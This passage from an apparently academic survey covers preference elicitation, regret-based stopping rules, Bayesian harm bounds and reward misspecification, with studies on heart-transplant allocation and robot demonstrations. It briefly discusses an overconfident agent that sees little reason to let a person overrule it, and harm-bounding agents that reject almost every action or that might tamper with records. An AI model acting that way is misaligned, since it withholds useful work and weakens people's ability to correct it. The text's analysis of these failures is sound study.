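A worst-case rule can allow for mistakes if someone is willing to limit how large they can be. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach in a system for agencies that allocate scarce housing to homeless people. Surveys of officials' preferences usually have room for about ten questions, so the paper fixes the number in advance and chooses questions that leave the worst-case regret as small as possible. The stopping point therefore depends on the officials' patience rather than on the regret, and someone then has to judge whether the remaining regret is acceptable.

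### How many questions it takes

Many of these programs assume that utility is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of an outcome's d attributes, with weights given by the person. For this case, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that a method that never fails needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of d log(1/ε) comparisons to estimate the utility of every possible outcome to within ε.

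The proof is a counting argument. It is possible to find about (1/ε)^(d−1) sets of weights that differ so much that no single estimate would be accurate enough for any two of them. The method must therefore be able to tell them all apart. Each comparison has three possible answers (the first outcome is better, the second is better, or they are equal), so Q comparisons can distinguish at most 3^Q cases. This gives

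3^Q ≥ c × (1/ε)^(d−1)

for some constant c, and taking logarithms gives the bound. With six attributes and an ε of 0.05, Q comes to about 14 if c is ignored. Halving ε adds only about three more questions, so high precision is fairly cheap when utility is linear.

This is what it takes to know the utility of everything, but choosing from a short list can take much less. Two comparisons were enough to find the best of A, B and C, even though they left w uncertain over a wide range.

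Without linearity, an agent may need to ask an impossibly large number of questions. Suppose it assumes only that preferences are monotone, meaning that more of any attribute is never worse. Zilberstein and colleagues consider outcomes that do well on exactly half of the attributes. None of these is at least as good as another on every attribute, so a person with monotone preferences could like any combination of them, and learning that the person likes one tells the agent nothing about the rest. With 20 attributes there are 184,756 such outcomes, and with 30 there are more than 155 million.

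If two people each have preferences of this kind, finding an outcome that both approve of is equivalent to a well-known problem in communication theory, in which two people hold separate lists and must find out whether any item is on both. In the worst case, this takes communication proportional to the number of possible items. An agent that always finds the outcome with the highest total utility for the two people therefore needs a number of bits that grows exponentially with d. A comparison with three possible answers provides at most 1.6 bits, so the number of questions grows exponentially too. Real preferences are unlikely to be this awkward, but an agent that assumes only monotonicity cannot rule this out.

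For this reason, practical systems assume some structure in what people want. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) compromises between a weighted sum and no structure by writing utility as a sum of smaller functions, each covering a few attributes that may interact. In its test, simulated customers chose a rental car with 26 attributes, which allowed 61 billion configurations. Thirteen small functions, with at most five attributes each, reduced the utility function to 378 numbers. Minimax regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions.

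The structure also made the questions easier, since people struggle to compare outcomes that differ in more than five or six ways. Most strategies that asked about only a few attributes at a time produced this early drop in regret. To reach zero, the program also had to ask about complete cars, because only the answers to those questions show how much one group of attributes matters compared with another. Braziunas and Boutilier took the grouping of attributes as given. If the grouping is wrong, the customer's true utility function may never have been in U, in which case the regret bound does not limit their actual regret.

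### Forty questions about heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues applied linear utilities to the allocation of donor hearts in the US. The current policy ranks patients by factors such as medical urgency, blood type and distance from the donor, and then by waiting time. In earlier surveys on organ allocation, people chose which of two patients, or which patient attributes, should have priority. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked people which of two overall results they preferred, then used an optimiser to find a policy that would produce good results.

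Each result had six numbers: the years of life gained per donor heart, the share of patients without a transplant who survive a year on the waiting list, the share who receive a heart within a year, the transplant rates for socio-economically and for biologically disadvantaged patients, and the average distance a heart travels. In one comparison, the second option added 0.7 years of life per heart and prevented 692 deaths a year on the waiting list, but patients from disadvantaged communities received 55 fewer transplants a year. Participants could answer that a pair was "too close to call".

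The program worked in two phases. In the first, it kept track of all the weights that fitted the answers so far and found a point near the centre of that set. It then constructed two results to compare, which would be equally good if the central weights were right and which differed in the direction where the program was most uncertain. Each answer ruled out some of the remaining weights.

The program can stop in this phase once the diameter of the set, the greatest distance between any two remaining candidates for the weights, is small enough. A small diameter is the certificate for stopping because, if the true weights are still in the set, the program's estimate must be close to them. But this phase sometimes stalls before it reaches the certificate, and nobody can say in advance how many questions it will need.

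After 30 questions, the program therefore switched to a second phase with a known limit. It generated millions of candidate weightings, spaced so closely that one of them had to be near the true one. It asked for comparisons to rank a small random sample of candidates, then used the ranking and the earlier answers to remove every candidate outside the sample that could not be the best. On average, each round removes at least half of the candidates. The expected number of questions grows roughly as d² times some logarithmic terms, which is more than the theoretical minimum but far from exponential.

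The accuracy target is equivalent to a bound on minimax regret. If the options included every possible mix of the six results, scaled to the same overall size, weights within ε of the truth would mean a maximum regret of ε²/2, or 0.00125 for the study's ε of 0.05. The researchers wanted this demanding standard because the policies hospitals can carry out will change, and accurate weights would still apply to the new ones.

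In simulations, the two-phase program needed fewer questions than either phase alone or an existing minimax-regret method. It needed about as many as the best existing algorithm, and its error was 30% lower when answers were noisy.

Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the real survey. They answered 39.8 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. Another 22 people gave up before the program could finish, after an average of 8.3 questions, and the researchers left them out. The results may therefore not represent the preferences of nearly half the people who started.

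Each participant then answered ten more questions as a check. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% without the pairs that participants had judged too close to call. When the researchers counted a prediction as wrong only if it missed by more than 0.1 in utility, the weights agreed with 93.6% of the clear answers. The remaining disagreements suggest that some people answered inconsistently or had preferences that were not quite linear. The certificate assumes that neither problem is serious, so it cannot detect them.

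The linear model did predict choices at least as well as a more flexible alternative. Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing, and the researchers gave language models these explanations along with the participants' earlier answers. The best of these methods predicted 79.2% of the check answers, compared with 82.3% for the linear model.

The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights. Years of life gained had the largest weight, at 0.37, followed by survival on the waiting list, at 0.28. They then trained a neural network to imitate the allocations that, in hindsight, would have been best in the first three months of 2019, and tested it on data from the rest of that year. The new policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight (a competitive ratio of 0.95), compared with 66% for the current policy.

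Most of that improvement did not require precise weights. A simple policy that gives each heart to the patient with the most years of life to gain reached 0.92. The learned weights made more difference to who received the hearts. The simple policy lowered the transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients from 58.5% to 56.2%, while the new policy raised it to 59.5%. For socio-economically disadvantaged patients, the simple policy raised the rate from 58.8% to 60.8%, and the new policy raised it to 66.2%.

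All these ratios use the learned weights to score the policies. They show that the optimiser did well by those weights, but they would look just as good if the survey had measured people's preferences incorrectly.

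## Stopping when the agent is confident in its own performance

A compromise between the average and the worst case is to stop when the regret is probably small. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed this rule for robots that learn a task from demonstrations. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a confidence level α, and the robot has enough demonstrations when

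P(regret ≤ ε, given the demonstrations so far) ≥ α

An equivalent test uses the α-quantile of the regret, which financial analysts call value-at-risk. This is the smallest number x for which the regret is at most x with probability at least α. The robot stops when x is at most ε.

In the example with options A, B and C, suppose the person has said they prefer A to B, so w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The agent would choose A. Its regret is zero when w is above 0.6 and 6 − 10w otherwise. The regret is at most 0.5 when w is at least 0.55, which has a probability of 0.90. The 95% quantile is 0.75, the regret when w is 0.525. With a tolerance of 0.5, the agent therefore stops if α is 0.90 and asks another question if α is 0.95. When α is 1, the quantile is 1, the same as the minimax regret.

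The quantile doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond it are. Suppose again that there is a 95% chance that w is 1 and a 5% chance that w is 0. Option A has zero regret with probability 0.95, so at 95% confidence the agent can stop however strict its tolerance, even though A would leave the person 10 worse off in the other 5% of cases. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) introduced the quantile bound that Trinh and colleagues use, and pointed out that other measures of risk would fit the same method. One is conditional value-at-risk, the average regret in the worst 5% of cases, which is 10 here.

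### From demonstrations to a verdict

Brown and Niekum give the example of a hospital robot that learns to help patients out of bed by watching people do it. The staff would want to know how far it might fall short of the best way to do the job before they let it touch a real patient. The robot cannot measure this directly, because it does not know the demonstrator's reward function. It can, however, calculate the shortfall under many reward functions that the demonstrations make likely. In Trinh and colleagues' version, the robot goes through these steps after each demonstration:

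1. It updates its posterior over reward functions by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. This method assumes that the person chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)). Q(s, a) is the total reward that the person can expect after taking the action and behaving optimally from then on. β measures how reliable the person is, with 0 meaning completely random choices.
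2. It draws a sample of reward functions from the posterior, in which likelier functions turn up more often.
3. It finds the best policy for the most probable reward function. This is the policy it will use if it stops now.
4. For each sampled reward function, it compares this policy with the best policy and with a policy of acting at random: normalised regret = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random), where V is a policy's expected total reward.
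5. It sorts the normalised regrets and finds the α-quantile, with a correction for the size of the sample. If the result is no more than ε, it stops.

The fourth step normalises the regret so that the tolerance doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward would double the regret without changing the person's preferences, but the normalised regret would stay the same. A user can read it as a percentage, where 0% is optimal and 100% is as bad as acting at random.

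The correction in the last step guards against a lucky sample. With 100 sampled reward functions, the obvious estimate of the 95% quantile is the 95th smallest regret, but by chance this may be too low. If the robot uses the 99th smallest instead, it can be 95% confident that it has not underestimated the quantile. With fewer than 59 samples, even the largest regret is not enough for 95% confidence. The correction accounts only for sampling error, so it does not help if the posterior itself is misleading.

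A robot can also reduce the quantile by changing its policy. In one of Brown and Niekum's examples, a single demonstration showed that red squares were worse than white ones, but not by how much. The policy for the most probable reward function treated red as only slightly worse. When they adjusted the policy to lower its 99% quantile, the new policy avoided the red squares because they might have been much worse.

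Trinh and colleagues apply their correction separately at each check, so a robot that checks after every demonstration has many chances to stop because of a lucky sample. *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (Wilson, 2024) addresses this problem in Bayesian optimisation, where an algorithm uses a probabilistic model to search for the best setting of something when each test takes a lot of time or money. The algorithm stops when it has a solution within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. Wilson reserves part of δ for sampling error and divides that part among all the checks, so the total chance of stopping by mistake stays within δ.

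Wilson proves that, under mild conditions, the search eventually stops. With a 95% target and the correct model, the algorithm returned a good enough solution in 96% to 100% of runs. When it had to estimate the model's settings from the data, the success rate fell to 88% and 92% on two comparable sets of problems. *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Wang and Wei, 2026) has since derived tighter regret bounds for one widely used search strategy and used them to derive stopping rules with the same kind of guarantee.

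### Tests with simulated and human teachers

Trinh and colleagues tested their rule on four simulated tasks. Two of them, crossing a grid with different kinds of terrain and driving in traffic, had a finite number of possible states. The other two, landing a spacecraft and reaching a goal without touching lava, had continuous states. The researchers set α to 0.95 and tried tolerances from 0.1 to 0.5.

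The researchers compared the rule with two simpler ones. Under the convergence rule, the robot stops when its policy has stayed the same for a set number of demonstrations. Under the validation rule, it sets aside some demonstrations and stops when its policy would choose the same action as the person in all of them. They scored each rule by its F1 score, which is 1 if the robot makes no mistakes and falls if it stops with regret above the tolerance or keeps asking for demonstrations once its regret is within it.

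In the two finite tasks, the confidence rule had F1 scores close to 1 and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation rule. The convergence rule used slightly fewer still, but its F1 scores were much lower. A policy may stop changing because several demonstrations in a row convey the same information. In the continuous tasks, the confidence rule needed far fewer demonstrations than either alternative. Its F1 scores were statistically significantly higher than the convergence rule's, but not significantly different from the validation rule's. The evidence that the confidence rule saves demonstrations is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is generally more accurate.

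In the finite tasks, the robot could save about another 13% of demonstrations by requesting the next one from the state where the quantile of its regret was highest.

In a small test with deliberately poor demonstrations, the robot's judgement of when to stop stayed more than 95% accurate until about 30% of the demonstrations were poor. The rate of stopping too early, which is the more dangerous mistake, stayed below 5% only until about 20% were poor.

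Eleven people then taught the robot the grid and driving tasks without knowing which rule it was using. The tolerance for the confidence rule was 0.3. Afterwards, the participants rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot's policy matched what they had intended.

| Task and rule | Share of states demonstrated | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, confidence | 22% | 4.31 |
| Grid, convergence | 45% | 3.47 |
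| Grid, validation | 64% | 4.00 |
| Driving, confidence | 25% | 4.15 |
| Driving, convergence | 69% | 3.00 |
| Driving, validation | 60% | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant in both tasks, but the differences in ratings were not. With only eleven participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference in satisfaction. With human teachers, the confidence rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than in the simulations, perhaps because people chose informative examples while the simulated teachers chose at random. This was true even though 14% of the human demonstrations in the grid task and 8% in the driving task were not optimal.

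### Why older guarantees required a million demonstrations

Earlier researchers had worked out how many demonstrations would guarantee a good policy. For a normalised regret of 0.1 at 95% confidence, Trinh and colleagues calculate that a 2004 bound by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng requires 1,624,056 demonstrations, and that a bound by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire requires 3,654,126. Even for a regret of 0.5, which is half as bad as acting at random, the bounds require 64,963 and 146,166.

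These bounds rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of many independent measurements is likely to be from the true average, whatever their distribution. Here the measurements are how often the demonstrator encounters each feature of the environment, such as a particular terrain. The likely error shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. A robot that matches these frequencies closely enough will do nearly as well as the demonstrator for any weights the person might give the features.

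The Bayesian method needs far fewer demonstrations because it also learns from the choices themselves. If a driver changes lanes to avoid a car, that is strong evidence that the driver dislikes collisions, however rarely they come up. Brown and Niekum gave a program one demonstration of safe driving and asked it to rank three policies. One avoided collisions but preferred the right-hand lane, one ignored other cars, and one tried to hit them. A bound based on frequencies ranked the safe policy last because its lane use differed most from the demonstrator's. The quantile bound ranked all three correctly.

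In a set of 200 random grids, the Bayesian 95% quantile bound after one demonstration averaged 0.94, in units of reward. A Hoeffding-type bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to get that low. Even so, the Bayesian bound was at or above the true regret 98% of the time. However, it depends on a prior over reward functions and a formula for how people choose actions, and the older bounds need neither. In these grids the demonstrations were perfect, and the program correctly assumed that they were close to perfect.

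*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) proves that a Bayesian robot can always reach its confidence target eventually, even if the demonstrator makes mistakes. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions and a known β. As long as no policy meets the target, there must be some state where the robot's action has a real chance of being seriously wrong. Seeing what the person does there gives the robot at least a minimum amount of information about its regret. Because the robot starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it can only repeat this a finite number of times before some policy meets the target.

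The robot chooses the demonstration it expects to be most informative about its regret, and ignores details of the reward function that would not affect its policy. In a grid of 100 squares with two possible starting points, a version of this method that gave more weight to frequently visited squares needed 50 demonstrations to be 90% confident that its regret was at most 0.1. In a smaller grid where the robot could start anywhere, the method only matched an older one in which the robot asks about the state with the highest regret quantile.

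The theoretical limit on the number of demonstrations is too large to be useful for planning. For 100 squares, four possible moves, β = 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, Bajgar and colleagues' formula gives about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. The limit shows that the robot will reach its target, but the robot has to monitor its posterior to tell when it has.

### Confidence in beating a safe default

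Sometimes a robot already has a policy that people know to be safe but mediocre. It may have come with the robot, or someone may have trained it for a related task. The practical decision is then whether to replace the old policy, and the distance from a perfect policy matters less. For this case, Trinh and colleagues propose a second rule based on

improvement = (V_robot − V_baseline) / V_baseline

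The robot calculates this for each sampled reward function and looks at the low end of the results. With α at 0.95, it stops when the improvement has a 95% chance of being at least as large as the user requires.

In the example with A, B and C, suppose C is already in use and the person has just said they prefer A to B. With a tolerance of 0.5 and an α of 0.90, under the regret rule the agent can switch to A. But there is a 20% chance that w is below 0.6, in which case the person would have been better off with C. The 5% quantile of the improvement is −12.5%, so under the second rule the agent would keep C and ask another question. If the person then said they preferred A to C, the agent could be 95% confident of an improvement of at least 3.3%.

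The improvement rule suits cases where keeping the baseline does little harm and a change for the worse would be hard to accept. But if the baseline is poor, a large improvement may still leave the robot far from the best policy, and only the regret rule would detect this. Unlike normalised regret, the percentage improvement also depends on where the utility scale starts. Adding 10 to the utility of every option changes no preference, but it makes every percentage improvement smaller. If the baseline has a negative value, the formula reverses the sign of an improvement.

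In Trinh and colleagues' simulations, F1 scores for the improvement rule were 1.00, 0.97 and 0.95 in the finite tasks when the required improvement was 20%, 40% and 60%. In the continuous tasks they were 0.99 throughout. Most of the extra mistakes at higher targets were cautious ones, in which the robot kept asking after it had already improved enough.

Developers of language models can use a similar test before they replace an existing model. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train a cost model on people's judgements of which of two responses is more harmful. They train a candidate language model to be helpful while keeping its estimated cost low, and test it on held-out prompts. If they are confident that its average cost is within a set limit, they release it. Otherwise the procedure returns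 "No Solution Found", and the developers can keep the existing model.

With an allowed failure rate of 10%, none of 30 trials produced an unsafe model. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials never showed the procedure rejecting a bad one. The procedure's guarantee also covers only the average score from the cost model, on prompts like those in the test. Users may send different prompts, and the cost model's scores may not match people's judgments of what is harmful.

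### Bounds on the probability of harm

Regret measures a wasted minute and a serious injury on the same scale. When an action might be dangerous, people may want a separate limit on its chance of causing harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how an agent can bound this chance without knowing which theory of the world is true. Each theory includes an account of what counts as harm, so the posterior includes uncertainty about what a safety rule means.

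Suppose an agent considers three theories, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Under these theories, an action has a 1%, 2% and 50% chance of causing harm, respectively. The weighted average is 6.2%, so an agent that accepts risks of up to 10% would go ahead. But if the third theory is true, the real risk is 50%. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible.

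To decide which theories are plausible, the agent ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if that theory's probability is at least k times the total probability of the theory and all those ranked above it. If k is 0.05, the agent keeps the third theory, the bound is 50%, and the agent does not act. If k is 0.2, the agent drops the third theory and the bound falls to 2%, which is lower than the average.

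Bengio and colleagues prove that if k is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never drops out. This works because evidence rarely counts heavily against the true theory, whose probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its starting value. The guarantee holds at all times at once, so an agent with an exact posterior can check as often as it likes without dividing δ among the checks the way Wilson does. It also holds when the agent's own actions affect what it observes.

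If the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution, the agent can use a simpler bound. It finds the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and estimated harm, and uses that theory's harm estimate as the bound. With enough data, this is at least as high as the true risk. But the proof does not establish how much data is enough, so the agent cannot use it to decide when to start trusting the bound.

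Unlike the rule for demonstrations, this approach limits severe harm directly, whatever the person's other preferences are, and the agent applies it to each action just before taking it. The agent can therefore allow one action and refuse another without deciding that it has learned enough in general. It still needs another way to tell which permitted actions are useful.

The main difficulty is excessive caution. In an experiment, an agent repeatedly chose among ten slot machines, and an episode ended in an explosion if a payout was too high. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely theories, so a guarantee with δ at 5% requires k to be below about 0.00005. When k was close to zero, the agent rejected almost every action, so it caused few explosions but earned little. When k was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of k, it performed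 much like an agent that averaged the risk over its posterior.

Small risks also add up. If each of the 25 actions in an episode had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one would be 93%. The limit on each action's risk therefore has to be much stricter than the risk people would accept over the whole episode.

Harm may also go unrecorded. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another may predict when the records show harm. No evidence can distinguish the two theories while the records are accurate. If k is small enough, Bengio and colleagues' agent will probably keep both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the agent can then avoid ever tampering with them.

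*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) builds this idea into a proposed system called Scientist AI. The system includes a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's action would violate at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) consider a system that withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of harm too much. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous despite this guardrail. However, they define danger by the posterior, and leave open whether the data contain enough information for it to reflect the relevant hazards.

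## When the agent is confident because its model of the human is wrong

The stopping rules so far all measure uncertainty within an assumed model of how a person's answers reflect their preferences. Chajewska and colleagues' program treated every answer as correct. Trinh and colleagues' robot assumed that people make mistakes at random and make worse ones less often. If such an assumption is false, an agent can calculate everything correctly and still stop with great confidence in the wrong preferences.

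Suppose that in the example with options A, B and C, w is really 0.4. B and C are then each worth 6 to the person, and A is worth 4. But the first score is more eye-catching, so the person gives it six times its true weight when answering questions. They answer using weights of 2.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.4 and 0.6, exactly as someone with a w of 0.8 would.

An agent that takes the answers at face value soon hears that the person prefers A to B and A to C. It concludes that w is above 0.6, where A is always best. It calculates that another question has no value and that the minimax regret and every quantile of the regret are zero. If it keeps asking, its estimate of w settles at 0.8, and it expects A to be worth 8. It chooses A, and the person loses 2. An agent this confident would also see little reason to let the person overrule it.

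### Answers that fit more than one set of preferences

The agent would do better if it knew that such a bias was possible. Suppose that after many answers it thinks two explanations are equally likely. Either the person answers accurately and w is 0.8, or the person overweights the first score and w is 0.4. A and C are then each worth 6 on average, and the expected loss is 1 whichever the agent picks. More questions of the same kind cannot reduce this loss, because both explanations predict the same answers.

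The first problem is misspecification, where a wrong assumption leads the agent to the wrong utility function. The second is unidentifiability, where several utility functions fit all the data the agent could ever collect. Unlike random mistakes, these problems don't average out.

| Problem | Posterior after many questions | Expected loss, as the agent calculates it | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
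| Random mistakes, correctly modelled | Close to w = 0.4 | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Unidentifiability | Split between 0.4 and 0.8 | 1 | 2 with A, 0 with C |
| Misspecification | Close to w = 0.8 | Close to 0 | 2 |

An unidentifiable preference at least shows up in the agent's own estimate of its expected loss, though what the agent does then depends on its stopping rule. If it must bring its expected loss below 0.5 before it stops asking questions, it will never stop. If it stops when no question is worth asking, it will stop immediately, with its expected loss still at 1.

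Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even if an agent knew what someone would do in every situation, that knowledge alone could not rule out any account of what they want. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The agent can observe only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Any reward function is compatible with that behaviour given a suitable planner, such as one that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

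In the small example, someone who chooses A over C and C over B may care only about the first score and choose well, or may care only about the second score and always pick the worse option. If the agent chooses A, its regret is 0 in the first case and 10 in the second.

The second explanation is absurd, but the usual way to exclude absurd explanations, which is to prefer simple ones, fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. One absurd explanation is that the person wants nothing and just behaves as they do. Another is that they want to perform exactly the actions they perform. A short program can build either from a description of the person's behaviour, so neither is much more complex than the simplest explanation available. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also leaves the behaviour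 unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

These results assume a reasonable choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Their main evidence is that an account of human bias needs a lot of detail. Irrelevant numbers, for example, influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account would have to include the size of each effect.

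Other kinds of ambiguity are harmless, as with the office-supplies robot that saw two staples. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds, assuming the agent's model of the person is right. For most kinds of data, the remaining candidates share the same best policies, so the agent can act well without knowing which one is true.

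An agent can learn less about people's preferences from comparisons with no mistakes than from comparisons with some. If people choose the worse of two options more often when the options are close in value, their error rate shows how far apart the options are. Perfectly consistent answers give only the order, which is not enough for decisions that involve risk.

The ambiguity can also become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose an action has two equally likely results, which the person values at 10 and 0. The action is worth 5 on average, but it would also be worth 5 if the values were swapped, so the person's choices do not show which result they like. If the first result later becomes 90% likely, the action is worth either 9 or 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the effects of actions change in this way, the data may place no limit on the learned value of the affected actions.

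Observing the person in several environments can resolve this ambiguity, and so can combining kinds of data that are ambiguous in different ways. Neither helps with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because an unknown planner can account for behaviour in any number of environments.

### Answers that point to the wrong preferences

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that have unlimited data and the wrong model. The person's true reward function is R*, and their behaviour is g(R*). The agent believes that a person with reward function R behaves according to f(R), so it settles on a reward function R′ for which

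f(R′) = g(R*)

R′ reproduces the person's behaviour exactly, however different it is from R*. In the example, this is how the agent arrives at 0.8.

Some errors in the agent's model of the human do more damage than others. If the agent assumes that people always act optimally, any error in that assumption removes the guarantee that it will learn which policies are best. Boltzmann rationality, the formula that Trinh and colleagues' robot uses, tolerates more error. An agent that uses it with the wrong β, or reliability, still eventually ranks all policies correctly. It also finds the best policy if people's mistakes follow some other pattern, provided that in every situation they choose the best action more often than any other. The person who overweights the first score doesn't meet this condition, because their most common answer is wrong.

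Neither model is robust to a wrong discount factor, the number by which a person multiplies the value of a reward that comes one step later. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.99 is indifferent between 1,000 now and a certain benefit next year. They must value that benefit at about 1,010 when it arrives, but an agent that assumes 0.98 infers a value of about 1,020. If the agent also plans with 0.98, the two errors cancel and it makes the same choices as the person. If it switches to the correct 0.99, it will give up as much as 1,010 now for something the person thinks is worth 1,000 now. This error determines the agent's choice when everything else at stake is worth less than 10.

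Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how large such errors can be. On their scale from 0 to 1, two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order. If the agent is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about what each action leads to, then for some true reward functions, the learned one can be about 0.5 away. They consider this a very large error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that this sensitivity should affect most models of human behaviour.

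An agent can also be wrong about which options the person had in mind. Suppose w is 0.8 and the person chooses C because they have not noticed A. If the agent thinks the person considered all three options, it will infer that w is between 0.4 and 0.6, choose C as well, and leave them 2 worse off. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) deals with such errors, which can be catastrophic.

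These are all worst cases. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how likely such cases are. They showed that, for tasks with a continuous range of actions, they could always construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but still misleads the agent badly. However, the construction gives this person a bias at precisely the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

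Hong and colleagues then proved a more encouraging result for people whose choices change smoothly with their preferences. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as some reward rises, it must not become more attractive again as that reward rises further. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how far the person's choice probabilities differ from the model's, and c is a constant that depends on the smoothness. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the bound. Small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward in tests on grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, which used simulated biases and data from real people.

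The condition fails in some simple navigation tasks. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions, because rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but lead to opposite actions. The bound is also hard to use in a stopping rule, because the agent could add it to its estimate of regret only if it knew D, which requires knowing how the person really chooses. The result is a good reason to improve models of people, but it gives the agent no way to tell when its model is good enough.

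### Rival models of human choice

Treating a person's systematic biases as random mistakes can be worse than learning nothing from their behaviour. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. A learner then tried to infer each person's reward function from their behaviour. When it treated the biases as random noise, its posterior could be less accurate than its prior.

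When the learner had the right model of the person's bias, however, most of the biases made people easier to learn from. In a driving example, a far-sighted driver behaves the same way whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, while one who doesn't like speed stays in lane, so the mistake reveals the preference. A learner that assumed the right type of bias, with only a rough idea of its strength, still did better than one that assumed random noise.

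Even a simple comparison can be interpreted in more than one way. In much of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two short clips of behaviour, and developers assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) suggest that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one with better decisions. In one of their examples, a car in the first clip is speeding towards a wall but has not hit it yet. In the second, a car escapes the same danger with a scrape. The first clip ends before the crash, so it has the higher total reward, but most people would probably prefer the second.

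The choice of model can reverse what the agent learns. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. If it gained 1 point per step instead, the totals for two clips of equal length would rise by the same amount, so the difference between them would not change. Under the total-reward model, no number of such comparisons can distinguish the two reward functions. Yet a robot maximising the first would hurry to the goal, while one maximising the second would avoid it for ever. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model does not have this problem, since different decisions are good under the two reward functions.

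To see which model describes people better, they taught 50 participants the payoffs in a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons. On a measure of prediction error where guessing scores 0.69, the total-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. When the researchers trained on about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies. With about 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often. These results understate the regret model's advantage, because the researchers had collected some of the comparisons to help the total-reward model. Without those comparisons, the total-reward model's policies were worse than acting at random. The regret model's own weakness is that it assumes people can recognise good decisions.

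Both models also assume that people already know what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its example, the user of a film service tries a range of genres before discovering that they love thrillers. If the service treats the early choices as evidence of settled tastes, it may conclude that the user likes everything and stop asking before the user has found out what they like.

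What an observer can learn depends on how the person learns. Suppose the observer knows only that the person's average regret per decision shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then find the best action by copying the person's latest one, and does nearly as well as the person. But it cannot learn how the other actions compare, because someone who always takes the same action may like only that one or may like all of them equally. If that action becomes unavailable, the observer doesn't know which to choose instead.

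Suppose instead that the person's choices gradually come to follow the Boltzmann formula with a known β. The observer can then infer the whole reward function, apart from a constant, from how often the person takes each action. If the person learns fast enough, the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero. This is possible because the person keeps making mistakes, which show which of the inferior actions they prefer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is not a realistic account of human limitations.

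### Attempts at repair

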